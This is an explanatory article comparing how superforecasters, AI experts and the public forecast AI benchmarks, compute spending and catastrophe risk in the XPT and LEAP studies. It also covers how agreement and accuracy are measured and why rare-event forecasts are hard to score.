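# How far forecasters agree, and how accurate they are, on trend-like and event-like questions about AI

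## The two kinds of question, the forecasters and the main studies

AI forecasting means putting numbers on what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and what good or harm will come of it. A forecast may be a probability (such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100), a date, or a range for a quantity such as the cost of the largest training run. Researchers have collected such forecasts for more than a decade from AI scientists, people who have forecast well on other subjects, and the general public.

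No one can yet check most of the forecasts people care about. A forecast for 2100, for example, cannot be checked for another 74 years. Until then, readers tend to look at whether forecasters agree. If AI researchers and skilled generalist forecasters reach the same number from different starting points, that is some reason to trust it, though both groups could be making the same mistake. If their numbers are very different, at least one group is wrong. Once forecasts have come due, readers can check their accuracy, which is a better test than agreement. Both agreement and accuracy may well depend on the type of question.

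### Kinds of question

A *trend-like question* is about the future value of a quantity that is measured repeatedly, so forecasters can extrapolate from past values. For example, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked for the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach by a given date on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a PhD student several days. A forecaster can work out how fast scores have risen so far, then consider why the rise might speed up or slow down.

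An *event-like question* is about whether or when a particular event with few or no close precedents will happen. An example is whether AI will cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Because there is no past series of such events to extend, forecasters have to reason from mechanisms and incentives, and from analogies that others may reject.

*Arrival-date questions*, which are about when AI will first reach a stated capability, such as having written three *New York Times* bestsellers, have features of both kinds. Reaching the capability for the first time is a single event, but the underlying ability usually builds up over years, and progress towards it can often be measured.

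Trend-like and event-like questions lie on a spectrum, and a question's place on it depends on how much the past constrains the answer. The wording of a question is a poor guide to this. If the FrontierMath question is rephrased as "Will a model score at least 90% by the end of 2030?", it has a yes-or-no answer, like a question about a war or a ban, but the past scores are just as informative. Rare events can also have useful histories. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps to run the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), used the example of lightning in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The chance that lightning kills someone this year has a solid base rate. The chance that it kills a random person fifty years from now has the same base rate, but that rate is less relevant because technology may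 change the risk. Extinction caused by AI has no base rate.

None of the studies below sorted its questions into trend-like and event-like in advance. Murphy and colleagues sort theirs by subject (inputs to AI, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios) and separately by the form of the answer. The form comes close to the distinction, since they mostly ask for a range when the subject is a measured quantity and for a probability when it is an event. But one can often rewrite a question from one form to the other, as the FrontierMath example shows. Readers therefore have to sort the questions themselves, and some could go either way. The question of when an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad looks event-like because it asks for an arrival date, but someone who sees the Olympiad as another benchmark, with a score every summer, could reasonably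 call it trend-like.

### Superforecasters and experts

The term *superforecaster* has a fairly definite meaning. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a large forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, and people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year earned the title. Others earned it through very accurate records on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasting. Good Judgment Inc., which runs the site, keeps the list of superforecasters and adds to it. According to Murphy and colleagues, most superforecasters qualified through the IARPA tournament, and follow-up research found that their accuracy persisted over several years, which suggests that they were not merely lucky.

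Their record consists mainly of questions about politics and economics, such as who would win a foreign election, where the price of gold would stand, or whether protests would break out in some country. The questions looked at most two years ahead. They included both trend-like questions, which have a data series like the price of gold, and event-like ones, though even the elections had many precedents. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, notes limited evidence that this accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike anything in the past. A question about AI catastrophe in 2100 falls into all three categories.

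Experts don't have to pass a comparable test. Researchers recruit them for their knowledge, as judged by publications, citations and jobs. An expert may understand language models extremely well without ever having had a prediction scored. There is also no agreed definition of an expert. "We don't really know what an expert is," Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, and studies may get different "expert views" simply because they define experts differently.

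### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI, which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Williams, in another post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two figures, which cannot be right, because a table in the same post shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions. About 30 AI experts answered those questions, so the XPT's "domain experts" on AI are a fairly small group. The remaining experts worked on other risks.

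FRI recruited its experts by writing to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, asking its contacts to spread the word, and issuing an open call titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Around 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, meaning its members were people willing to spend four months on the tournament and may not represent experts in general.

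The experts who took part may not have been typical. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also quote dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. One commenter suggests that experts who sign up for such an odd project, and stick with it, may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. No one has tested this guess, but some of any gap between the two groups could come from recruitment rather than expertise.

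The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, and everyone had the chance to revise again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and updated if it learned something new.

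Forecasters gave reasons as well as numbers throughout. The teams combined these rationales into a wiki that set out the best argument for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the remaining disagreements. The organisers offered cash prizes for good rationales because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe the exercise as a hybrid of a persuasion contest and a forecasting contest.

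Participants discussed their forecasts remotely and in writing, which may not have been ideal for changing minds. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week and the original reasoning had faded from memory by the time they came. Another kept wishing for a call to discuss the disagreements in depth.

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. In the interview, Karger says that everyone answered a core set about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, then a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, with the option of doing more. The figure of 172 probably counts each target date separately. The shorter-run questions covered topics such as scores on AI benchmarks, spending on the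 largest AI training run, the cost of green hydrogen and the state of democracy. For quantities, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which recorded their uncertainty along with a best guess.

The FRI team spent about six months defining its terms, and its definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI ran to three pages. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, so two people who seemed to disagree about it may only have been talking about different things.

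FRI held part of its grant in escrow to pay participants bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. For questions about dates too distant for such bonuses, it rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

The XPT had many shorter-run questions and only 169 participants, so too few people gave both an early and a late answer to the same shorter-run question. Karger calls this a flaw. It limits comparison of the two kinds of question, because the XPT can show how opinion on catastrophe moved over four months of argument but offers only final forecasts on benchmarks and spending.

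### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Unlike the XPT, which was a single intense event about many dangers, LEAP covers only AI and surveys the same people roughly every month, asking five or six questions each time. FRI plans to run it for at least three years. Starting in the second year, LEAP will repeat some earlier questions, which should show whether individual panelists have changed their minds.

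Murphy and colleagues report on the first three rounds, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Most of the public group had been diligent participants in earlier FRI studies, so they are probably more attentive than ordinary poll respondents.

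Recruitment of experts was much more systematic than in 2022. The researchers first drew up four lists of experts, then sent invitations. The lists covered highly cited authors and writers of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models, and staff of the main policy institutes. Invitees could also recommend others. After the researchers expanded the lists, they contained about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (around 7%) completed a survey.

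People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it, and here they did in two respects. About 28% of the experts who answered the first round had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of the original list, and only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, against 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting, a standard practice in opinion polling that counts the answers of over-represented groups for less and those of under-represented groups for more. This brought both figures close to those of the original list. But weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded, so it will not correct the sample if busy people, or people bored by talk of superintelligence, stay away for reasons unrelated to age, employer or ideology.

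On most questions about quantities, LEAP participants give quantile forecasts, entering their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone who enters 40, 60 and 80 for a future FrontierMath score thinks there is a 25% chance that the score will be below 40, a 50% chance that it will be below 60, and a 25% chance that it will be above 80. For events, participants give a probability. They see background information and any past series, so everyone starts from the same data on trend-like questions. They also write rationales, and FRI gives prizes for the best rationales and for accuracy. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the typical superforecaster 90, even though experts were paid twice as much. A few questions are about what the panel will say later, and those need separate treatment because the outcome is an opinion.

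### The AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. Grace and her colleagues survey people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 they contacted researchers who had published at two conferences, and 352 responded (a 21% response rate). In 2022, 738 responded (17%). For the 2023 survey they expanded the list to six publication venues, and 2,778 responded (about 15%). The 2023 survey has by far the largest sample of experts discussed here, but it also uses the narrowest definition of an expert, since publishing a machine-learning paper does not require having thought about economics, policy or catastrophe.

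The core questions are about when AI will reach certain milestones and how good or bad its long-run effects will be. For the milestones, some respondents are given a time span, typically 10, 20 or 50 years, and estimate the probability that AI will reach the milestone by then, while others are given a probability and estimate the number of years. The wording has stayed similar enough to compare surveys, but most of the respondents are different each time, so the median can shift because the sample changed as well as because people changed their minds. Murphy and colleagues point out that payment did not depend on accuracy. Some milestones are also hard to judge from outside, which limits what anyone can learn from these surveys about who was right.

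Metaculus is a public website, open since 2015, where anyone can register, forecast on a question and revise the forecast until the question closes. Journalists and researchers usually quote its *community prediction*. On a yes-or-no question, this is the median of users' latest forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. On a question about a date or a quantity, the site combines users' whole probability distributions in a similar way. The community prediction therefore moves as news arrives. The forecasters also change over time and differ between questions, because people choose what to forecast on. Nobody screens them for expertise or past accuracy, though many are keen hobbyists with long records. The site does have many settled questions about single events, which the XPT and LEAP mostly lack so far.

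### The common summary

People who discuss these studies often say that experts and superforecasters agree about near-term AI benchmarks and computing power but disagree about catastrophe and policy. This summary originated with the XPT's organisers. In the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, FRI reports significantly more agreement about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risks, though it acknowledges that a noticeable spread remained. Karger went a little further in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He said there was some disagreement about measures of AI progress, but the real disagreement was about whether regulators would step in and whether the progress would be dangerous.

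The XPT's trend-like and event-like questions also differed in how far ahead they looked, so this finding may not be about the type of question. The benchmark and spending questions mostly had dates within a few years, while the most quoted catastrophe forecasts were for 2100. If the groups were closer on benchmarks, the reason could be that there was a series to extend, or that 2024 was nearer than 2100. LEAP can partly help separate these explanations because it has both measured quantities and one-off events with target dates of 2030 and 2040. The summary also covers only agreement, and two groups can give nearly the same forecast for a benchmark and both miss by a wide margin.

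## How agreement and accuracy are measured

Two forecasts can be close on one scale and far apart on another. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Two groups who gave 70% and 62% for some other event, such as an AI system winning a particular competition, would be 8 points apart. By this measure, they would disagree about three times as much as the XPT groups did.

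The gap between 3% and 0.38% is smaller than the gap between 70% and 62% when measured in percentage points, but larger when measured in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.0309, and 0.38% to odds of 0.0038, so the experts' odds were about 8 times the superforecasters'. For 70% and 62%, the odds are 2.33 and 1.63, a ratio of only 1.4.

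Odds and percentage points are both legitimate scales for measuring disagreement. Comparing odds shows how much evidence it would take to move from one forecast to another. To go from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. Percentage points are more useful for weighing stakes, because the expected harm from an event rises in proportion to its probability. But forecasts of catastrophe are often very small, so they can look close together in percentage points even when they are far apart in odds. The common summary that the groups split on catastrophe is implicitly based on something like the odds scale.

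How people enter their answers can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard's critique of LEAP, cites an earlier FRI survey on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. One of LEAP's researchers replied that this is a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than with wording in general. That seems right, but many questions about catastrophe are meant to measure very low probabilities.

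### Distances between numeric forecasts

Forecasts of quantities have no odds to compare, and the raw difference between two forecasts depends on the unit. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. It also asked how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year, and the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes. The differences of $1 and 0.28 million tonnes are not comparable, but the ratios are. The larger hydrogen forecast is 1.3 times the smaller, and the larger capture forecast is 1.9 times the smaller. Analysts usually take the logarithm of such a ratio, so that forecasts of twice a value and half of it are equally far from it.

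Log ratios suit quantities that can grow many times over, like the cost of a training run. They work badly for a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the score but may mean only a few more correct answers.

Another way to measure agreement is to divide the gap between two groups' medians by the spread of answers within one group. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 9% to 30%, so the 8-point gap between the groups is about 0.4 of the 21-point spread among experts. At least a quarter of the experts gave a lower figure than the public's median. However, this measure can make a group whose members disagree widely seem close to another group even when their medians are far apart.

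A finding of no statistically significant difference between two groups may mean that they agree or that the sample was too small to tell. A small gap can be significant in a sample of 1,400 members of the public, while a large one can fall short of significance with 30 AI experts, as in the XPT.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

Members of a group can disagree with each other even when the group's median matches another group's. LEAP asked for the chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Each person may also be unsure of their own forecast. On the work-hours question, the typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, a range about as wide as the range of best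 guesses across experts.

Murphy and colleagues put the two sources of variation together with a standard result called the law of total variance:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's means

Suppose there are two forecasters. One expects 20, the other expects 40, and each has a standard deviation of 10. Each forecaster's own variance is 100. Their means are each 10 away from the average of 30, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement.

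Across the LEAP questions that let experts express a range, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them. The split varies by question and date. For work hours, the share from uncertainty within forecasters fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the standard deviation of the pooled forecasts grew from 5.7 to 22 points. Individual experts were less sure about 2030 than about 2025, and disagreement between them increased proportionally more.

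These percentages depend on assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution. Experts gave only three points of their distributions, and half of each person's probability lies outside the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers filled in the rest by fitting a standard curve to each person's answers. They used a beta distribution if the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. Variance depends heavily on extreme values, so a curve with fatter tails could raise the share due to uncertainty even if the experts' answers stayed the same. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results are less reliable in the tails.

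Some of the 51% may come from forecasters interpreting questions differently rather than disagreeing about AI. In the third round, forecasters read a question about AI in school classrooms in opposite ways, and the researchers dropped it. Any milder misreadings of other questions would still count as disagreement. The decomposition also excludes events for which experts gave a single probability, so it describes mainly trend-like questions and can't show whether experts disagree more about event-like ones.

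### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome of a yes-or-no question is known, one can score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For an event given probability p, the score is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

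| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 62% | 0.144 | 0.384 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.0009 | −3.51 | −0.030 |
| 0.38% | 0.992 | 0.00001 | −5.57 | −0.004 |

The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If the unlikely event happens, the forecasters who said 3% and 0.38% get nearly the same Brier score, because both were almost as wrong as possible. Their log scores are about 2 units apart. Someone who said 0% would get a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity.

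Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A person who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25. However, Murphy and colleagues note that a large reward for the top few performers may tempt people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe, since an extreme forecast that turns out to be right is more likely to win.

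LEAP uses the Brier score for events. For quantities, it scores each percentile separately, with a penalty that depends on the size and direction of the error. If a forecaster's 25th percentile is 40 and the result is 60, the penalty is 0.25 × 20 = 5. If the result is 20, the penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15, because the forecaster gave only a 25% chance to a result below 40. At the median, errors of the same size receive the same penalty in either direction.

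### Mechanical baselines and the advantage of a median

Forecasters can score well simply because the questions are easy, so researchers compare them with simple rules that need no judgement. A no-change baseline predicts that a value will stay at its latest level or that an event won't happen. A trend-extrapolation baseline extends the recent rate of change.

A forecaster can beat one trend and lose to another on the same question, because the trend depends on the period and the type of curve chosen. In March 2025 OpenAI's model o3-mini solved about 9% of the FrontierMath problems, and by mid-April its o4-mini solved 19%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% before the end of 2025. A line fitted to a longer period would be much flatter, and an S-shaped curve would flatten as it neared 100%.

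How hard the baselines are to beat also depends on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute says they did well in the XPT partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Always forecasting "no" gets a perfect score on unlikely events until one happens, but a no-change forecast is easy to beat when a benchmark score doubles in a year.

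Taking the median of a group's forecasts is another mechanical step that can improve accuracy, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. In the XPT, it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. If three people forecast 40, 60 and 95 and the result is 65, they miss by 20 points on average, but their median misses by only 5. If they instead forecast 40, 45 and 50, the median does no better than the average forecaster, because all three forecasts are too low. A fair comparison of accuracy therefore doesn't mix individual forecasts with group medians.

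The median also protects against outliers, which matters a great deal for small probabilities. If one of the XPT's 88 superforecasters had raised an answer from near zero to 50%, the group's mean would have risen by more than half a percentage point, which is more than its median forecast for AI extinction. The median would hardly have moved. Some readers will think this sensible, but others will object that it discards the views of a worried minority who may know something.

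### Why rare events test forecasters so little

Suppose one person gives 3% to each of a long series of independent events and another gives 0.38%. We can use the log score to work out how many events it would take to find out who is right, because the difference between two forecasters' total log scores measures how strongly the outcomes favour one over the other. An observer who starts with no preference needs a difference of ln(20), or about 3.00, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

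- When an event happens, the 3% forecaster gains ln(0.03 / 0.0038) = 2.07 on the rival.
- When it doesn't, the 0.38% forecaster gains ln(0.9962 / 0.97) = 0.0267.

If 3% is right, the 3% forecaster gains an average of 0.03 × 2.07 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.036 per question. Dividing 3.00 by 0.036 gives about 80 questions. If 0.38% is right, the other forecaster gains an average of 0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.07 = 0.019 per question, so reaching the same odds takes about 160 questions.

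Luck also has a large effect. Even if 3% is the right probability for each event, there is about an 8% chance that none of the first 83 events will happen, in which case the record would favour the wrong forecaster by about 9 to 1.

This is so slow because the events are rare. Two forecasters who give 26% and 74% are just as far apart, with odds that differ by a factor of about 8, but around six questions would separate them. A decade in which AI causes no catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence against someone who had given a catastrophe a 3% chance, and almost no evidence about which of two low forecasts was better. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

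The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. A single advance in language models can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, and someone who expected faster progress will be right on all of them. A rough formula for the effective number of questions is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between results. If the 38 questions in the XPT's first settled batch had an average correlation of 0.1, a modest figure chosen for illustration, they would carry about as much information as 8 independent questions. At that correlation, no number of questions could carry more information than 10 independent ones. Asking about the same catastrophe in 2030, 2050 and 2100 adds little, because if it never happens, all three questions resolve to "no" for the same reason.

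### Reciprocal scoring

Many of the most important questions can't be scored by waiting for outcomes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for supplementing accuracy scores with measures of how well people predict each other's judgements. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had already described the best-known method, which divides forecasters with strong records into separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer they come.

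The hope is that the easiest way to predict what careful people will answer is to be careful oneself. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the method, *Mantic Monday 11/15*, explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

But forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on answers other than the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one gains by switching alone. The low-effort answers are ruled out if Bob and Charlie know that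 someone in the group will always do the serious modelling and believe that everyone who does it will reach the same number. The second condition is hard to meet on a subject like AI catastrophe, where people who have studied it for years still disagree.

Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method could fail. Forecasters may expect their peers to be biased and copy the bias. Someone with private information may leave it out because the other group won't have it. They propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. Friends in different groups could also swap answers, so the organisers should keep membership anonymous.

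In June 2021 researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The Brier group could win a prize for accuracy under the Brier score, the reciprocal group for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group by chance. On the main measure, a standardised error in which lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's whole probability distributions, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

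This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder when they have no other reason to. But the questions were about outcomes less than four weeks away and mostly concerned quantities with historical data. People who can guess what superforecasters think about next month's oil price may have no special insight into the year 2100.

Participants in the XPT gave their own long-range forecasts and also predicted other people's. Superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts others' forecasts, than experts did. According to Hadshar, however, their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so the XPT can't show whether they scored higher because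 of better judgement or because they already knew how other superforecasters think.

### Questions that a panel settles

LEAP settles questions with published data where it can. If no data exist on the due date, the panelists will estimate the true value (a "nowcast"). A few questions are instead about the panel's own later opinions. In one, forecasters predict what percentage of the expert panel will call each of several weaknesses of AI, such as hallucination, a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

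The most quoted of these questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. When FRI released its report on November 10, 2025, it confused this predicted share of panelists with a probability, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

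Bouchard objected within days and explained the problem on November 20: FRI had reported a predicted share of votes as a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning; the chance might be 80% or more. The blogger titotal took up the argument with FRI in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. By December 2, FRI had changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

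An example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. On the same assumptions, an expert who gave 23% as the expected vote share would believe that rapid progress had about a 4% chance.

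No one can convert the published figure back into a probability this way, because the average may well mix answers to different questions. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal suspects that many people simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster has said that he did.

FRI's researchers defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no clear answer to score, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn individual's own view from that of his peers. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each had other support, which titotal accepted. But two people can both predict that half the panel will say "rapid" for unrelated reasons. One may think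 rapid progress is as likely as not, while the other thinks the panelists seem to answer at random. titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking separately what the panel will say. Only the second answer could be scored, but readers would at least know what the experts believed.

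## Benchmark scores, compute and spending

Contrary to the common summary, superforecasters and experts gave different forecasts for AI benchmarks and computing power in the XPT. The clearest evidence comes from three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. Language models scored higher on all three than participants expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability that each group assigned to the results. The table also includes the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

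| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts' probabilities were 12, 18 and 23 percentage points higher than the superforecasters' on the three benchmarks, but only 2.6 points higher on human extinction by 2100. Measured in odds, the groups were further apart on extinction, where the experts' odds were 8 times the superforecasters', than on the benchmarks, where they were about 2.7, 4.3 and 3.1 times as high. Even by this measure, the groups disagreed substantially about the benchmarks.

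These probabilities make the groups look further apart than their best guesses were. The results were at the high end of what most people expected, where a small difference between medians makes a large difference to the probability. Suppose two forecasters expect scores of 50 and 56, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 15 points. The first gives a 9% chance to a score of 70 or more, and the second gives 18%, twice as much, although their medians are only 6 points apart. This may partly explain why FRI reported fair agreement on near-term AI progress when the tournament ended, and then found such different probabilities once the results came in.

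### Training runs and chips

FRI also asked how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI training run by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert said $60 million, 1.7 times as much. The expert figure includes experts of all kinds because only five to seven AI specialists answered the compute questions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost $43–50 million. If that is right, the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was lower than the cost of a model that already existed when the tournament closed. However, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, and outsiders did not know its cost. The experts' forecast of $60 million for 2024 was almost the same as Epoch's estimate for the largest training run of 2023 ($61 million), so it could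 be right only if spending had stopped growing.

The groups' forecasts were closer on spending growth, and both expected it to be slow. Hadshar calculated that the low and high ends of their forecasts for 2024 and 2030 implied annual growth of 6–11% for superforecasters and 6–20% for experts. Epoch, extrapolating from the past, used a range of 34–91%, which doesn't overlap with either. A run costing $35 million in 2024 would cost about $65 million in 2030 at 11% annual growth, while one costing $61 million in 2023 would cost about $470 million in 2030 at 34%.

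Participants knew about the trend but didn't expect it to last. Most started from the cost of current projects and multiplied it by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of data would keep language models small. Those who gave high forecasts pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money AI would bring in.

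Forecasts could also be too high. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. She lowered her estimate of the chance of this in 2022. Hadshar points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch's estimate of the cost of the most expensive run in 2023.

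The XPT's chip question was about the price of a given amount of computing speed. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 to about 7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per dollar. Epoch's 2023 estimate of operations per dollar was already above their 90% interval. One cause was that some participants used old price data, so they unknowingly forecast that chips would cost more in the future than they already did.

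A third question was about training efficiency, measured by how much less computation a program needs to learn to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Efficiency improved 44-fold in the seven years to 2019, doubling about every 16 months. At that rate, the total improvement would be about 380-fold by 2024 and 9,800-fold by 2030. The superforecasters' medians implied a slightly slower rate, doubling every 19 months between 2024 and 2030. A later Epoch analysis of historical data found a doubling every nine months. This question is weaker evidence than the other two because the public table on which participants based their forecasts had only a few entries, and new ones were rarely added.

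On all three questions, participants had past data and forecast slower progress than the data suggested, while Epoch's figures pointed to faster progress than they forecast.

### Closer medians in LEAP

LEAP's experts and superforecasters agree much more. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions in the first three rounds, and that experts tended to expect slightly more progress where the groups differed. The large gaps are between experts and the public. For example, experts forecast that 18% of work hours would be AI-assisted, while the public forecast 10%. On FrontierMath, the median expert expected the best model to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

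The fourth round, in late 2025, included a question similar to the XPT's compute questions. Participants forecast the total capacity of the world's largest data centres, measured by the electric power they can draw. That capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the median forecasts for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are 92 gigawatts for experts, 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. The difference between experts and superforecasters is not statistically significant. Both medians are well inside the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62–108 gigawatts, which may have anchored both groups' forecasts.

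Even when medians match, forecasters may have different reasons for their forecasts. In the same round, some participants saw the data-centre boom as a financial bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies increase revenue without hiring more people. Forecasts within a group can also vary widely. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected a top score of 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

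The groups may have been closer in LEAP than in the XPT for several reasons. LEAP participants see the past series before they answer, which rules out mistakes like the old chip prices. Superforecasters may have learned from the surprises after 2022. LEAP also recruited different experts, in a different way. Some of the change may also reflect a difference in measures, because the LEAP figures are medians, while the XPT benchmark figures are probabilities of surprisingly high scores. No one has determined how much each of these explanations contributes.

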